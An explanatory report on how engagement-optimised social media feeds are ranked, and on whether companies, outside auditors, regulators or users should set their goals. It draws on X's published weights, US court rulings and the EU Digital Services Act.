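# Who should set the goals of engagement-based recommender systems: oversight, transparency and measures of a good society

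## How feeds are ranked and what engagement optimisation means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or news stories, for each user. Every large social media platform runs one, because people post far more than anybody has time to read. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites this figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and concludes that a mainstream platform can no longer realistically offer only a chronological feed.

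A feed needs a rule for ordering its items, and most platforms base that rule on engagement, which is recorded behaviour on the platform such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement optimisation means ranking items mainly by how much engagement the system predicts they will produce. A ranking system's objective is the quantity the company builds it to increase, and much of the argument about social media is ultimately about that objective.

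### From candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to describe because it has published large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and more fully in 2026. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, some of them from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for posts, and a search picks out the posts whose numbers best match the user's (X, 2026). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline and put the number of candidates at about 1,700. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

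For each remaining candidate post, a model then estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile, and so on. X's documentation of May 2026 lists 15 such actions, including negative ones such as blocking the author or reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the larger August 2026 release, counts about sixty predictions. The models in effect learn from how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. They are not especially accurate in individual cases. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and attributes the low rates to people's unpredictability rather than bad engineering.

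The value model, a formula that weights each predicted behaviour, then combines the predictions into one score per post. Sorting by that score produces most of the final order, and further adjustments produce the rest. On JOPR's reading, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, down to a floor of 0.25, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep three quarters of their score. Another step pushes down posts that resemble others already high on the list, and another lifts an occasional post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, giving it a chance to find an audience. Safety checks then remove posts judged to be spam or too violent. The system selects 50 posts but shows 35, so the spare ones can replace any that are removed.

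Facebook, YouTube and TikTok differ from this in many details. The sequence of gathering, predicting, scoring and adjusting is broadly common to them all.

### The value model

In its plainest form the value model is a weighted sum, with one term for each action the system predicts:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a system predicts only likes and replies, and uses those predictions to decide which of two posts goes at the top of a user's feed. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of each. The table shows their scores under four sets of weights. The first two sets are invented, and X has published the other two.

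| Weight of a like, weight of a reply | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | A |
| 1 and 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 | B |
| 0.5 and 13.5 (X, 2023) | 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 | B |
| 0.5 and 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | B |

The predictions are the same in every row. Only the value the company puts on a reply changes, and the order flips as soon as a reply counts for more than two likes. By choosing the weights, the company sets the feed's objective. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe prediction as a forecasting task and weighting as "a judgment made by the platform". Better data can settle how likely a reply is, but whether a reply is worth fifteen likes also depends on what the feed is for.

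Weights can also be negative. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect, and X's August release set it at −234. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report post B, B loses 0.234 points. Its score in the last row then falls from 0.22 to just below zero, and A comes first. As JOPR points out, the weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong.

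X recently changed a ranking weight to steer what people see. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that draw people in by making them angry. His remark, which appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, also said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen as a result. According to JOPR's reading of the published code, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. Either way, X aimed to keep rewarding conversation but to favour conversation between people who know each other.

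However, changing the weights does not always amount to changing the objective. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 system as a simulation and then put in the August 2026 weights, which cut the reply weight by more than half. The order of posts barely changed (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.995, where 1 means no change). The small example above suggests how this can happen. A reply went from being worth 27 likes to being worth 10, but both values are well past the point where B overtakes A, so B ranks first either way. Li and Gao argue that adding the terms together matters more than the particular weights, because in a sum a high chance of likes can make up for a low chance of replies. If they are right, the form of the formula is as much a part of the objective as the weights are.

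### How companies choose the weights

Companies settle most such questions by A/B testing. Engineers give a changed version of the system to a randomly selected group of users and leave a control group on the old version. Because users are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Engineers usually compare how much people use the app and whether they keep coming back to it, which the industry calls retention.

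Platforms profit from retaining users. Recommender systems "generate profit by increasing user engagement with content", according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). When Twitter first released its code in 2023, Messing noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that it was unusual for a company to open up a product at the core of its monetisation strategy. In October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced models that would better predict how long people spend viewing a post, along with a chart of rising "user active seconds". More time on the platform leaves more room for advertisements, although the announcement does not establish that advertising was the reason, as IBTimes UK notes in *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and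 How to Fix Them* that business models drive designers' decisions, and that the best choices for safety are sometimes not the most profitable.

Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. The first version suppressed objectionable material, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one.

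Short A/B tests can also miss long-term effects. A test of a few weeks can detect that a feed leaves people feeling bad by the evening, but it will probably miss a feed that people enjoy for half a year and then judge to have been a waste of time. Companies sometimes run longer comparisons. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Companies can also run a long-term holdout, which keeps a group of users on an older or different ranking for months, but this is too slow to test each of the many small changes a platform makes in the meantime.

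Running an A/B test for longer will not reveal harm to society as a whole, because the method assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another. If a ranking change damages an election, the control group also lives under the resulting government, so the test may show no difference between the two groups.

Companies also change the weights over time. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's reading of X's successive releases, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three intermediate values.

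### Engagement as a proxy

Likes and viewing time are proxies for things that matter but are hard to measure. The company cares about income and returning customers, and the user perhaps about being amused or well informed. These can't be measured for a single post at the moment the system has to decide what to show, whereas engagement can be measured for every post almost immediately. Judging how well engagement tracks what people want requires a closer look at the experiments.

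A measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This tendency, known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a reason for caution about optimising for engagement. Clicks may be a fair sign of interest as long as nobody acts on them, but a system that searches millions of items for those with the most predicted clicks will find many that people click for some other reason, such as a misleading picture. People who post also see what gets shown and make more of it, which further weakens the link between clicks and interest.

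YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to viewing time because clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site. Something similar may be happening with replies on X. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards those posts' ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so it is unclear whether this penalty is in force. Such repairs replace one measure with another, which then comes under the same pressure. This applies to viewing time too, since a heated argument can hold a reader's attention for as long as a useful explanation.

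Goodhart's law applies to a wellbeing score or a measure of political trust used as a target, just as it applies to engagement. The severity of the problem depends on how loosely the measure is tied to its purpose and how easily people can raise it without serving that purpose.

### Three questions that are often run together

Public debate tends to treat three questions as one: who sets the objective, who may see and check it, and what it should be. A good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the others.

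How much a platform discloses about its ranking, who controls the ranking and what it ranks for are separate questions. In the 2025 X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero and the real values were stored elsewhere, so a reader could learn which behaviours the system predicted but not how it weighted them. In August 2026 the company published weights but withheld the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders can therefore see a good deal more than before, but X still sets the weights alone and the system still ranks by engagement. A company could also rank for its users' wellbeing without telling anyone how, and a user with complete control over the formula might choose the most absorbing feed on offer.

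Laws also mix the questions of who may inspect a recommender system, what goals it may pursue and who sets them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special duties on very large platforms. To allow inspection, they must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and give approved researchers access to data. They must assess and reduce risks to society, which limits the goals they may pursue. They must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, which gives users a small part of the decision, although the company still writes the ranking formula.

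Those who would leave the goals with companies argue that companies can test and correct their own products. They also point to the risk, central to the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, that too much regulation of feeds invites government control over information. Supporters of outside scrutiny would let companies go on choosing the goals but give researchers and regulators the access to data that the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, considers necessary for any lasting solution. Those who favour legal limits doubt that a business that depends on attention will restrain itself, and want the law to restrict engagement optimisation where it does harm. Advocates of user choice would let each person select a ranking, including rankings from suppliers other than the platform. The most ambitious proposal is for feeds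 to promote measured social goods, such as wellbeing or understanding between political opponents, and treat engagement as secondary.

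## The case for letting companies set the goals

People who want companies to set their feeds' goals make one practical argument and one argument of principle. The practical argument is that a company sees how people respond to its feed, can change it within days and loses money if it picks a bad objective. The argument of principle is that companies choose and order other people's speech, as editors do, and the state should not direct editors. Either argument could hold without the other, since a newspaper editor with poor judgement still has the right to choose the front page, and a company might be the most competent body to set a feed's goals even in a country that gave it no such right.

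### Volume, exit and advertisers

Facebook users share more than 100 billion messages a day, and people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. These figures appear in the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the leading American case on feeds. Something has to pick the few dozen items each person sees, and no way of picking them is neutral. Newest-first order, for example, favours whoever posts most often.

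The companies add that ranking also serves the public. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila, a federal trial judge in San Jose, considered YouTube's and TikTok's argument that, with so much material, people may not find what they want through search alone. He was unpersuaded because young people, the subject of the disputed law, can still search for themselves. But a search box mostly helps people who already know what to ask for, and the companies have a point that much of a feed's value comes from showing people things they wouldn't have searched for.

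On this view, market pressure limits the goals companies can choose. Social media apps are mostly free, so a user who tires of one can open another, and the company will see the loss in the retention figures it tracks in A/B tests. New controls over what a feed shows let dissatisfied users adjust it instead of leaving. Advertisers also put pressure on companies, because they do not want their products to appear beside abuse or gore.

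Advertisers sometimes leave a platform. In July 2023 Elon Musk wrote that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Three years earlier, more than a thousand companies paused their spending on Facebook in protest at hate speech, but Facebook's revenue for that quarter still rose 22% on the year before. It had around ten million advertisers, most of them small, and few could easily do without it. Advertisers also react mainly to what appears next to their advertisements, so they have little reason to leave a feed that keeps people up too late or gradually makes them think worse of their neighbours.

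### Why people pay with attention

Critics often trace engagement optimisation to advertising, which brings in over 97% of Meta's revenue, and propose subscriptions instead. Research by economists gives the companies some support. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) treat the attention users give to advertisements as a price, and try to measure how much users mind it.

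The researchers recruited 1,810 Facebook users in the United States, who installed an extension in their desktop browsers. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. It then hid nearly all advertisements from one randomly chosen group. For another group, it replaced the advertisements Facebook had targeted at each user with the same number meant for someone else. Each group had its own control group. The main phase lasted six weeks, and the extension kept working for about thirteen more.

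Hiding advertisements cut their number by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook. That is an elasticity of about 0.07 (6 divided by 82), so a 10% cut in advertising would increase time spent by less than 1%. The response stayed small for all nineteen weeks. People are far more sensitive to being charged money. In a simulation based on these estimates, funding by advertising earned about as much profit as a subscription and left users better off. In a version where users could choose, about 17% paid for a feed without advertisements, and the overall results hardly changed.

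The other treatment, which showed people badly targeted advertisements, had a larger effect. In the long run, they spent 13% less time on Facebook. This suggests that targeting can serve users' interests, although it does not settle whether they would agree to the data collection behind it.

So advertising may well be the way of paying that most people prefer. It also gives a company a particular reason to care about time. In simplified form, the two sources of income in the economists' model are:

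advertising income = price of ad time × ads per unit of content × time spent × number of users

subscription income = fee × number of users

Extra time spent scrolling directly raises advertising revenue but not subscription revenue, though a subscription service still wants people to find it worth the fee. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' finding that advertising is efficient holds the quality of content constant, and they cite earlier work, some of it their own, suggesting that pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour toxic posts. The experiment therefore supports funding feeds through advertising more than it supports ranking them for engagement.

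The experiment also bears on the claim that users can leave. People whose advertisements got worse used Facebook less, but neither treatment noticeably moved people to or from competing platforms such as X and Reddit. Neither treatment changed how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks. The experiment changed advertisements rather than ranking, and only on desktop computers, so a much worse feed might still drive people away. But the threat of losing users to a competitor looks too weak to support the market argument.

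### Ordering speech as an editorial act

The argument of principle does not depend on how well markets work. It was argued most fully after Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. Texas barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, while Florida's restrictions included, among other things, a ban on demoting posts by or about political candidates. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

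The US Supreme Court reasoned from two of its earlier rulings. In 1974 it ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to the paper's criticism, and in 1995 that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a group whose message they did not want. In both cases, deciding which of other people's speech to include was a form of expression. Five justices took the same view of Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, where the companies use their own written standards to remove, label or demote posts. The justices considered it irrelevant that the platforms let nearly everything through, since the parade had also been open to almost everybody, and that nobody would mistake a user's post for the company's own opinion.

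Texas had argued that the feeds were biased against conservatives and that its law would restore the balance. The majority replied that the government has no business judging whether private speech is properly balanced. NetChoice highlighted a similar passage against letting government change private speech to reach its own idea of "speech nirvana". The objection applies to well-meant goals as well as partisan ones, because the next government inherits any power to improve the mix of speech. State control of recommendation algorithms in China gives some support to that worry. The Court left room for laws with other purposes, such as protecting competition.

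The decision is less clearly binding on other courts than its language suggests. The justices did not strike down either law. They sent both cases back because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole and the lower courts had not examined how they applied to services such as direct messaging. Three justices who agreed only with that outcome called the rest of the opinion non-binding. The reasoning has still been influential. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that in June 2026 the trial judge in the Florida case refused to decide it for either side without a trial, but again described content moderation as protected.

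### Feeds that only follow behaviour

In a footnote in *Moody*, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standard of content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explained why such feeds might be different. If people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But it is harder to say whose opinion a feed expresses when the algorithm shows each user whatever it calculates they will like.

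Much of engagement optimisation falls into this gap, because a value model that adds up predicted likes, replies and viewing time reflects no opinion about what a post says. Both sides noticed this at once. EFF, a digital-rights group, read the decision as protecting personalised feeds that apply a company's own rules, and noted that the Court had not ruled on personalisation based on behaviour alone. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, went further. It argued that the Court had protected only the enforcement of content guidelines, so platforms would have to prove that any other kind of curation deserves protection.

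The companies answer that giving an audience what it wants is an old editorial policy. Silberling, in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, reports that a spokesperson for TikTok, which is also fighting a newer California law on feeds for under-16s, said that book stores, television networks and streaming services all choose material by customer preference. The comparison has force, because a tabloid that prints whatever sells has as much legal protection as a paper with high principles.

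The courts began to address the gap in a case about California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Nelson, writing for three federal appeals judges, declined to block that part of the law. On Davila's account, the ruling places feeds on a spectrum from those that express the platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. Placing a particular feed on the spectrum requires facts about how it works, which NetChoice, a trade association, could not supply for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore sued individually.

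In August 2026 Davila refused the companies' request to suspend the law while the case continued. Each company had told him what its feed expresses. YouTube said the message was that the user will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Davila held that this was not a message, because the companies decide only to show whatever a user will find interesting and use a prediction to determine what that is. He called the resulting feed a mirror, and wrote that nobody at these companies shows a user cat videos because they believe cats are good. He contrasted this with a rule against hate speech, where people have made a moral judgement about the content itself. The companies also argued that their staff had chosen engagement as the objective. Davila did not dispute this, but he denied that such a choice expresses anything.

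That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Whether a reply should count for fifteen likes is a judgement about what a feed is for, as critics of the platforms usually point out. X's published code also contains rules that don't reflect anyone's behaviour, such as one that occasionally boosts a post by a little-known author. On the other hand, the engineers who set a weight can't know which posts it will favour, whereas an editor ordinarily knows what is in the newspaper. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material efficiently.

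The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could change the result. The companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he declined to suspend enforcement during the appeal. If his reasoning survives, companies will face an odd incentive, because a feed ranked by the company's own idea of quality would have the strongest protection and one ranked purely by engagement the weakest. Companies also take a risk by claiming the feed as their own speech. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes the theory that the more a feed counts as the platform's own expression, the less the law protects it.

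### How YouTube changed its objective

Companies point to their record as evidence that they would use the right to choose goals well, and YouTube's record is probably the strongest. In 2012 YouTube switched its goal from clicks to viewing time, and the number of views immediately dropped by 20%, according to a 2021 company blog post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there. YouTube kept the change because it believed that people who actually watched what they had clicked on would come back.

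Viewing time was also a flawed measure, because people can watch something for an hour and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer a survey, so the company trained a model on the answers it had to predict everyone else's, and held back some real answers to check the predictions. In 2026 Goodrow told the court in San Jose that the system was "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".

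In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting false cures or claiming that the earth is flat. It said later that year that Americans' viewing of such videos through recommendations, excluding channels they subscribed to, had fallen by an average of 70%. Satisfaction surveys would not have produced this change, because someone who believes in a false cure may well give a video promoting it five stars.

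YouTube replaced a bad proxy without any law requiring it, and accepted a drop in its headline metric as a result. But the first two changes served the company's long-run interest in keeping its viewers. The third addressed harm that extended beyond the viewer, and it came seven years after the switch to viewing time, following sustained criticism from journalists and Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. Outsiders also cannot tell how much weight YouTube now gives to predicted satisfaction relative to viewing time.

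### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

Facebook made an even bolder change in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would aim to foster "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content. Feeds would show a larger share of posts from friends and family and a smaller share of videos and news from publishers. He cited research suggesting that talking with people we care about is good for wellbeing while passive scrolling may not be, and warned investors and users that people would probably spend less time on Facebook.

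To put this into practice, the company had to decide what made an interaction meaningful. Its points scale became public in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. The scale did not account for tone, so a substantial comment earned the same points whether it was insulting or grateful. The ranking also credited a post with the interactions it would probably attract further down a chain of reshares, which helped material that spread far from the person who first posted it.

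Researchers inside the company soon wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The parties have an interest in blaming the algorithm, and internal memos are weaker evidence of the change's effects than a controlled experiment would be, though they are useful evidence of what the company knew. The stated aim may also not have been the only one, because the documents show that comments and other interactions had been declining through 2017 and that staff worried people might eventually stop using Facebook.

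The company replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that a ranking change had not caused them. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. There was some truth in this, as Facebook stopped using the prediction about chains of reshares for political and health content in 2020. But according to an internal account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Two years after adopting that measure as a proxy for something good, the company was treating a fall in it as a reason not to fix the feed. It followed much the same pattern when it chose the weaker model for demoting posts that users judged "bad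 for the world".

The episode still offers some support for company control. In 2018 many critics wanted what Zuckerberg promised, less passive viewing and more contact with friends, and a regulator might easily have written the same goal into a rule. The mistake was in the weights, which a company can change in an afternoon, far faster than a legislature could. But that speed helps only if the company uses it. In 2017 Facebook gave the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and by 2019 its data scientists had found that posts attracting it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight in stages and reached zero only in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported from the same documents that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were just as active as before.

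## The case for outside scrutiny of goals that companies still set

The public learned how Facebook scored comments and reactions only through leaked documents, more than three years after the company adopted the scoring scale. Supporters of outside scrutiny don't want the public to depend on leaks. They would let companies keep choosing what their feeds are for, but would require them to disclose their choices and let other people test the results.

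### What secrecy prevents

The market argument for company control assumes that users can compare feeds and leave a bad one. But users who do not know what a feed promotes can hardly tell whether to blame the feed, their friends or the times they live in for what they see.

Legislators have a similar difficulty. Many American bills would restrict personalised feeds or favour newest-first order. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington, argues that a ban on personalisation is misdirected, because personalisation can also help people get what they want in the long run. But a legislature that cannot see which part of a ranking system does the harm has some reason to restrict the whole system.

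Secrecy also holds back independent research. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence that recommender systems harm users and spread false or extreme material as mixed. They attribute part of the uncertainty to the companies, which keep their systems opaque and restrict research through their terms of service. They think openness towards overseers, such as regulators, matters more than openness towards users, because effects on a whole society do not show up in any one person's feed.

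Disclosure also interferes less with speech than control does. A company required to publish the weight it puts on replies can keep that weight unchanged, and the government gains no say over what the feed promotes. But the difference is one of degree, because American law also limits the government's power to compel speech. Moehring and colleagues report that a federal appeals court found a 2022 California law likely to violate the First Amendment because it required companies to disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Explaining what counts as hate speech comes close to stating an opinion, while a ranking weight looks more like a fact about a product. A 2024 Minnesota law requires companies to disclose facts of this sort, including how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to report every product experiment on more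 than 1,000 users.

### Code, weights, inputs, targets and outcomes

"Algorithmic transparency" can mean at least five different disclosures, and they are useful for different purposes.

Published code shows which behaviours a system predicts and which rules it applies afterwards, which can settle some rumours. After Twitter released its code in 2023, Messing investigated reports that the company was pushing down posts about Ukraine and concluded they were wrong. But what the code does in practice depends on the trained models and the data, and Messing pointed out that Twitter had just raised the price of its data to $500,000 a year. Code also reveals less as machine learning replaces hand-written rules. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X announced in January 2026 that it had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from its ranking. A trained model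 now determines what is relevant from each user's history, and the code doesn't show why it ranks one post above another.

Weights show how much a company values one behaviour relative to another, but not how much those choices change what people see. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, this did not necessarily multiply their reach by the same amount, because reach also depends on how users react and how the system responds to them in turn. Only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run an A/B test. Similarly, in Li and Gao's simulation, a much lower reply weight left the order of posts almost unchanged.

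A list of input signals shows what information a company uses to rank content. YouTube's viewers could learn from it whether their Google searches affect their recommendations. But it would not show how much weight each signal gets, so a company could list survey answers even if they barely affected its rankings.

The internal targets that managers expect their teams to meet probably reveal more about a company's purpose than its ranking weights do, since a team with a target for time spent can adjust weights, notifications and layout until it meets the target. Mark Zuckerberg once told the US Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spend. At a trial over social media addiction, a plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to the Daily Journal's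 *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a deposition for another case, he said time spent had been one of the major goals but the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. A milestone may be a forecast rather than a target, and a few documents picked by an opposing lawyer are weak evidence of which it is. Regular disclosure of team targets would make it much easier to tell.

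Measured outcomes show what a feed does to people or to the spread of information. For years Twitter kept a holdout group without personalised feeds, and it published a comparison with other users. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the ranked feed amplified politicians' posts more than the chronological one did, and right-leaning news organisations more than left-leaning ones. Nobody could have learned this by reading the code, but the comparison alone cannot explain the tilt, which might come from the ranking weights, users' tastes or the way some outlets write. Companies also measure outcomes without publishing them. Meta surveyed minors about hate speech and unwanted sexual advances, and the answers became public only through litigation by state attorneys general.

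### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU has made some of these disclosures compulsory. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why. The law firm Freshfields notes in its guide *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that companies need not list every parameter. Moehring and colleagues found that most of the statements only list signals. Only TikTok and Snap disclosed anything about how they weight signals, and both gave engagement the most weight.

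Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, face stricter duties. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that this is because services with the widest reach can affect people most. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube are all subject to these duties.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include risks related to illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk.

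Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and lists testing and adapting the recommender system as one of them. An explanatory passage of the law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 88*, adds that companies may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations". This moves from scrutiny towards control, because although the company still picks the remedy, it may no longer be free to keep an objective that its own assessment has found to cause serious harm.

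Article 37 makes the company pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and to its premises, and answer their questions. To protect their independence, auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, sell the company other services on the same matters within a year of the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them.

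Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check the company's compliance, and can make the company explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. Researchers can also apply for data if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, disclose their funding, can keep the data safe and will publish their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study risks to society in the EU and measures against those risks.

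The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers can get access to company data. Its examples of what they can request include records of what individual users saw and how they responded, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Access to the A/B tests could matter a great deal, because outsiders could then see what the company had learned about a change to its feed. Companies must publish a catalogue of their data, but researchers may also request data not listed in it. The national regulator where the company is established has 80 working days to decide whether to issue a request. The company then has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing it would endanger security or confidential information. Any objection must include an alternative.

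Under Article 42 the company must publish its risk assessment, its countermeasures, the audit report and its response to the auditors within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information, but it must give regulators the complete version and its reasons for removing anything.

None of these articles expressly requires a company to publish the targets it sets for its ranking teams or to run experiments long enough to detect slow effects.

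### The Better Feeds proposals

Moehring and colleagues want companies to keep setting the goals of their recommender systems and outsiders to scrutinize those goals. Their working group had sixteen members, including Arvind Narayanan and several people with industry experience. They wrote their main proposals with American law in mind.

The group wants platforms to disclose the metrics used to judge the teams that design recommender systems. A large platform may track thousands of metrics, and publishing all of them would make the few important ones hard to find. A team's pay and recognition may depend on only a handful, so those reveal the company's priorities. If a company consistently judged its teams on engagement alone, without measuring satisfaction or harm, the group would consider that a cause for alarm. A company could publish one list of targets and give its staff another, so the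 group wants auditors to check that the two match.

The group also wants companies to publish their ranking weights in a form that outsiders can compare. A company could make the weight on viewing time look sixty times smaller by measuring time in seconds instead of minutes, without changing the order of a single feed. The proposed remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal, which measures how much the signal varies:

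reported weight = weight × standard deviation of the signal

Suppose predicted viewing time has a weight of 6 per minute and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The standardized weight is the product of the two, 12. It is the same if time is measured in seconds, because the weight becomes 0.1 and the standard deviation 120. Companies would publish only the quartile each standardized weight falls into, such as the largest quarter, and not the number itself. If a neural network produces the score directly, the company would disclose what it trained the network to score as valuable.

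The proposal for long-term holdouts would cost companies more. Each year, a platform would keep a new, representative group of users on the version of the product from the start of the year for at least twelve months, while everyone else got the year's changes. The platform would compare how many people in each group still used it, what they reported in surveys, and how they scored on measures such as wellbeing and conflict, then publish the totals. If the changes raised clicks at first but left people dissatisfied by the end of the year, the published totals would show the holdout group doing better. The company would not have to reveal what it had changed. Auditors would check that it had not neglected the older version to make the new one look better.

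Such an experiment could show whether a year's changes had served users, but not which change was responsible. Like shorter A/B tests, it would also miss much of the harm to society. The group adds that, for countries outside the United States, platforms should continuously publish samples of the public posts that spread furthest and of what people see in a typical session.

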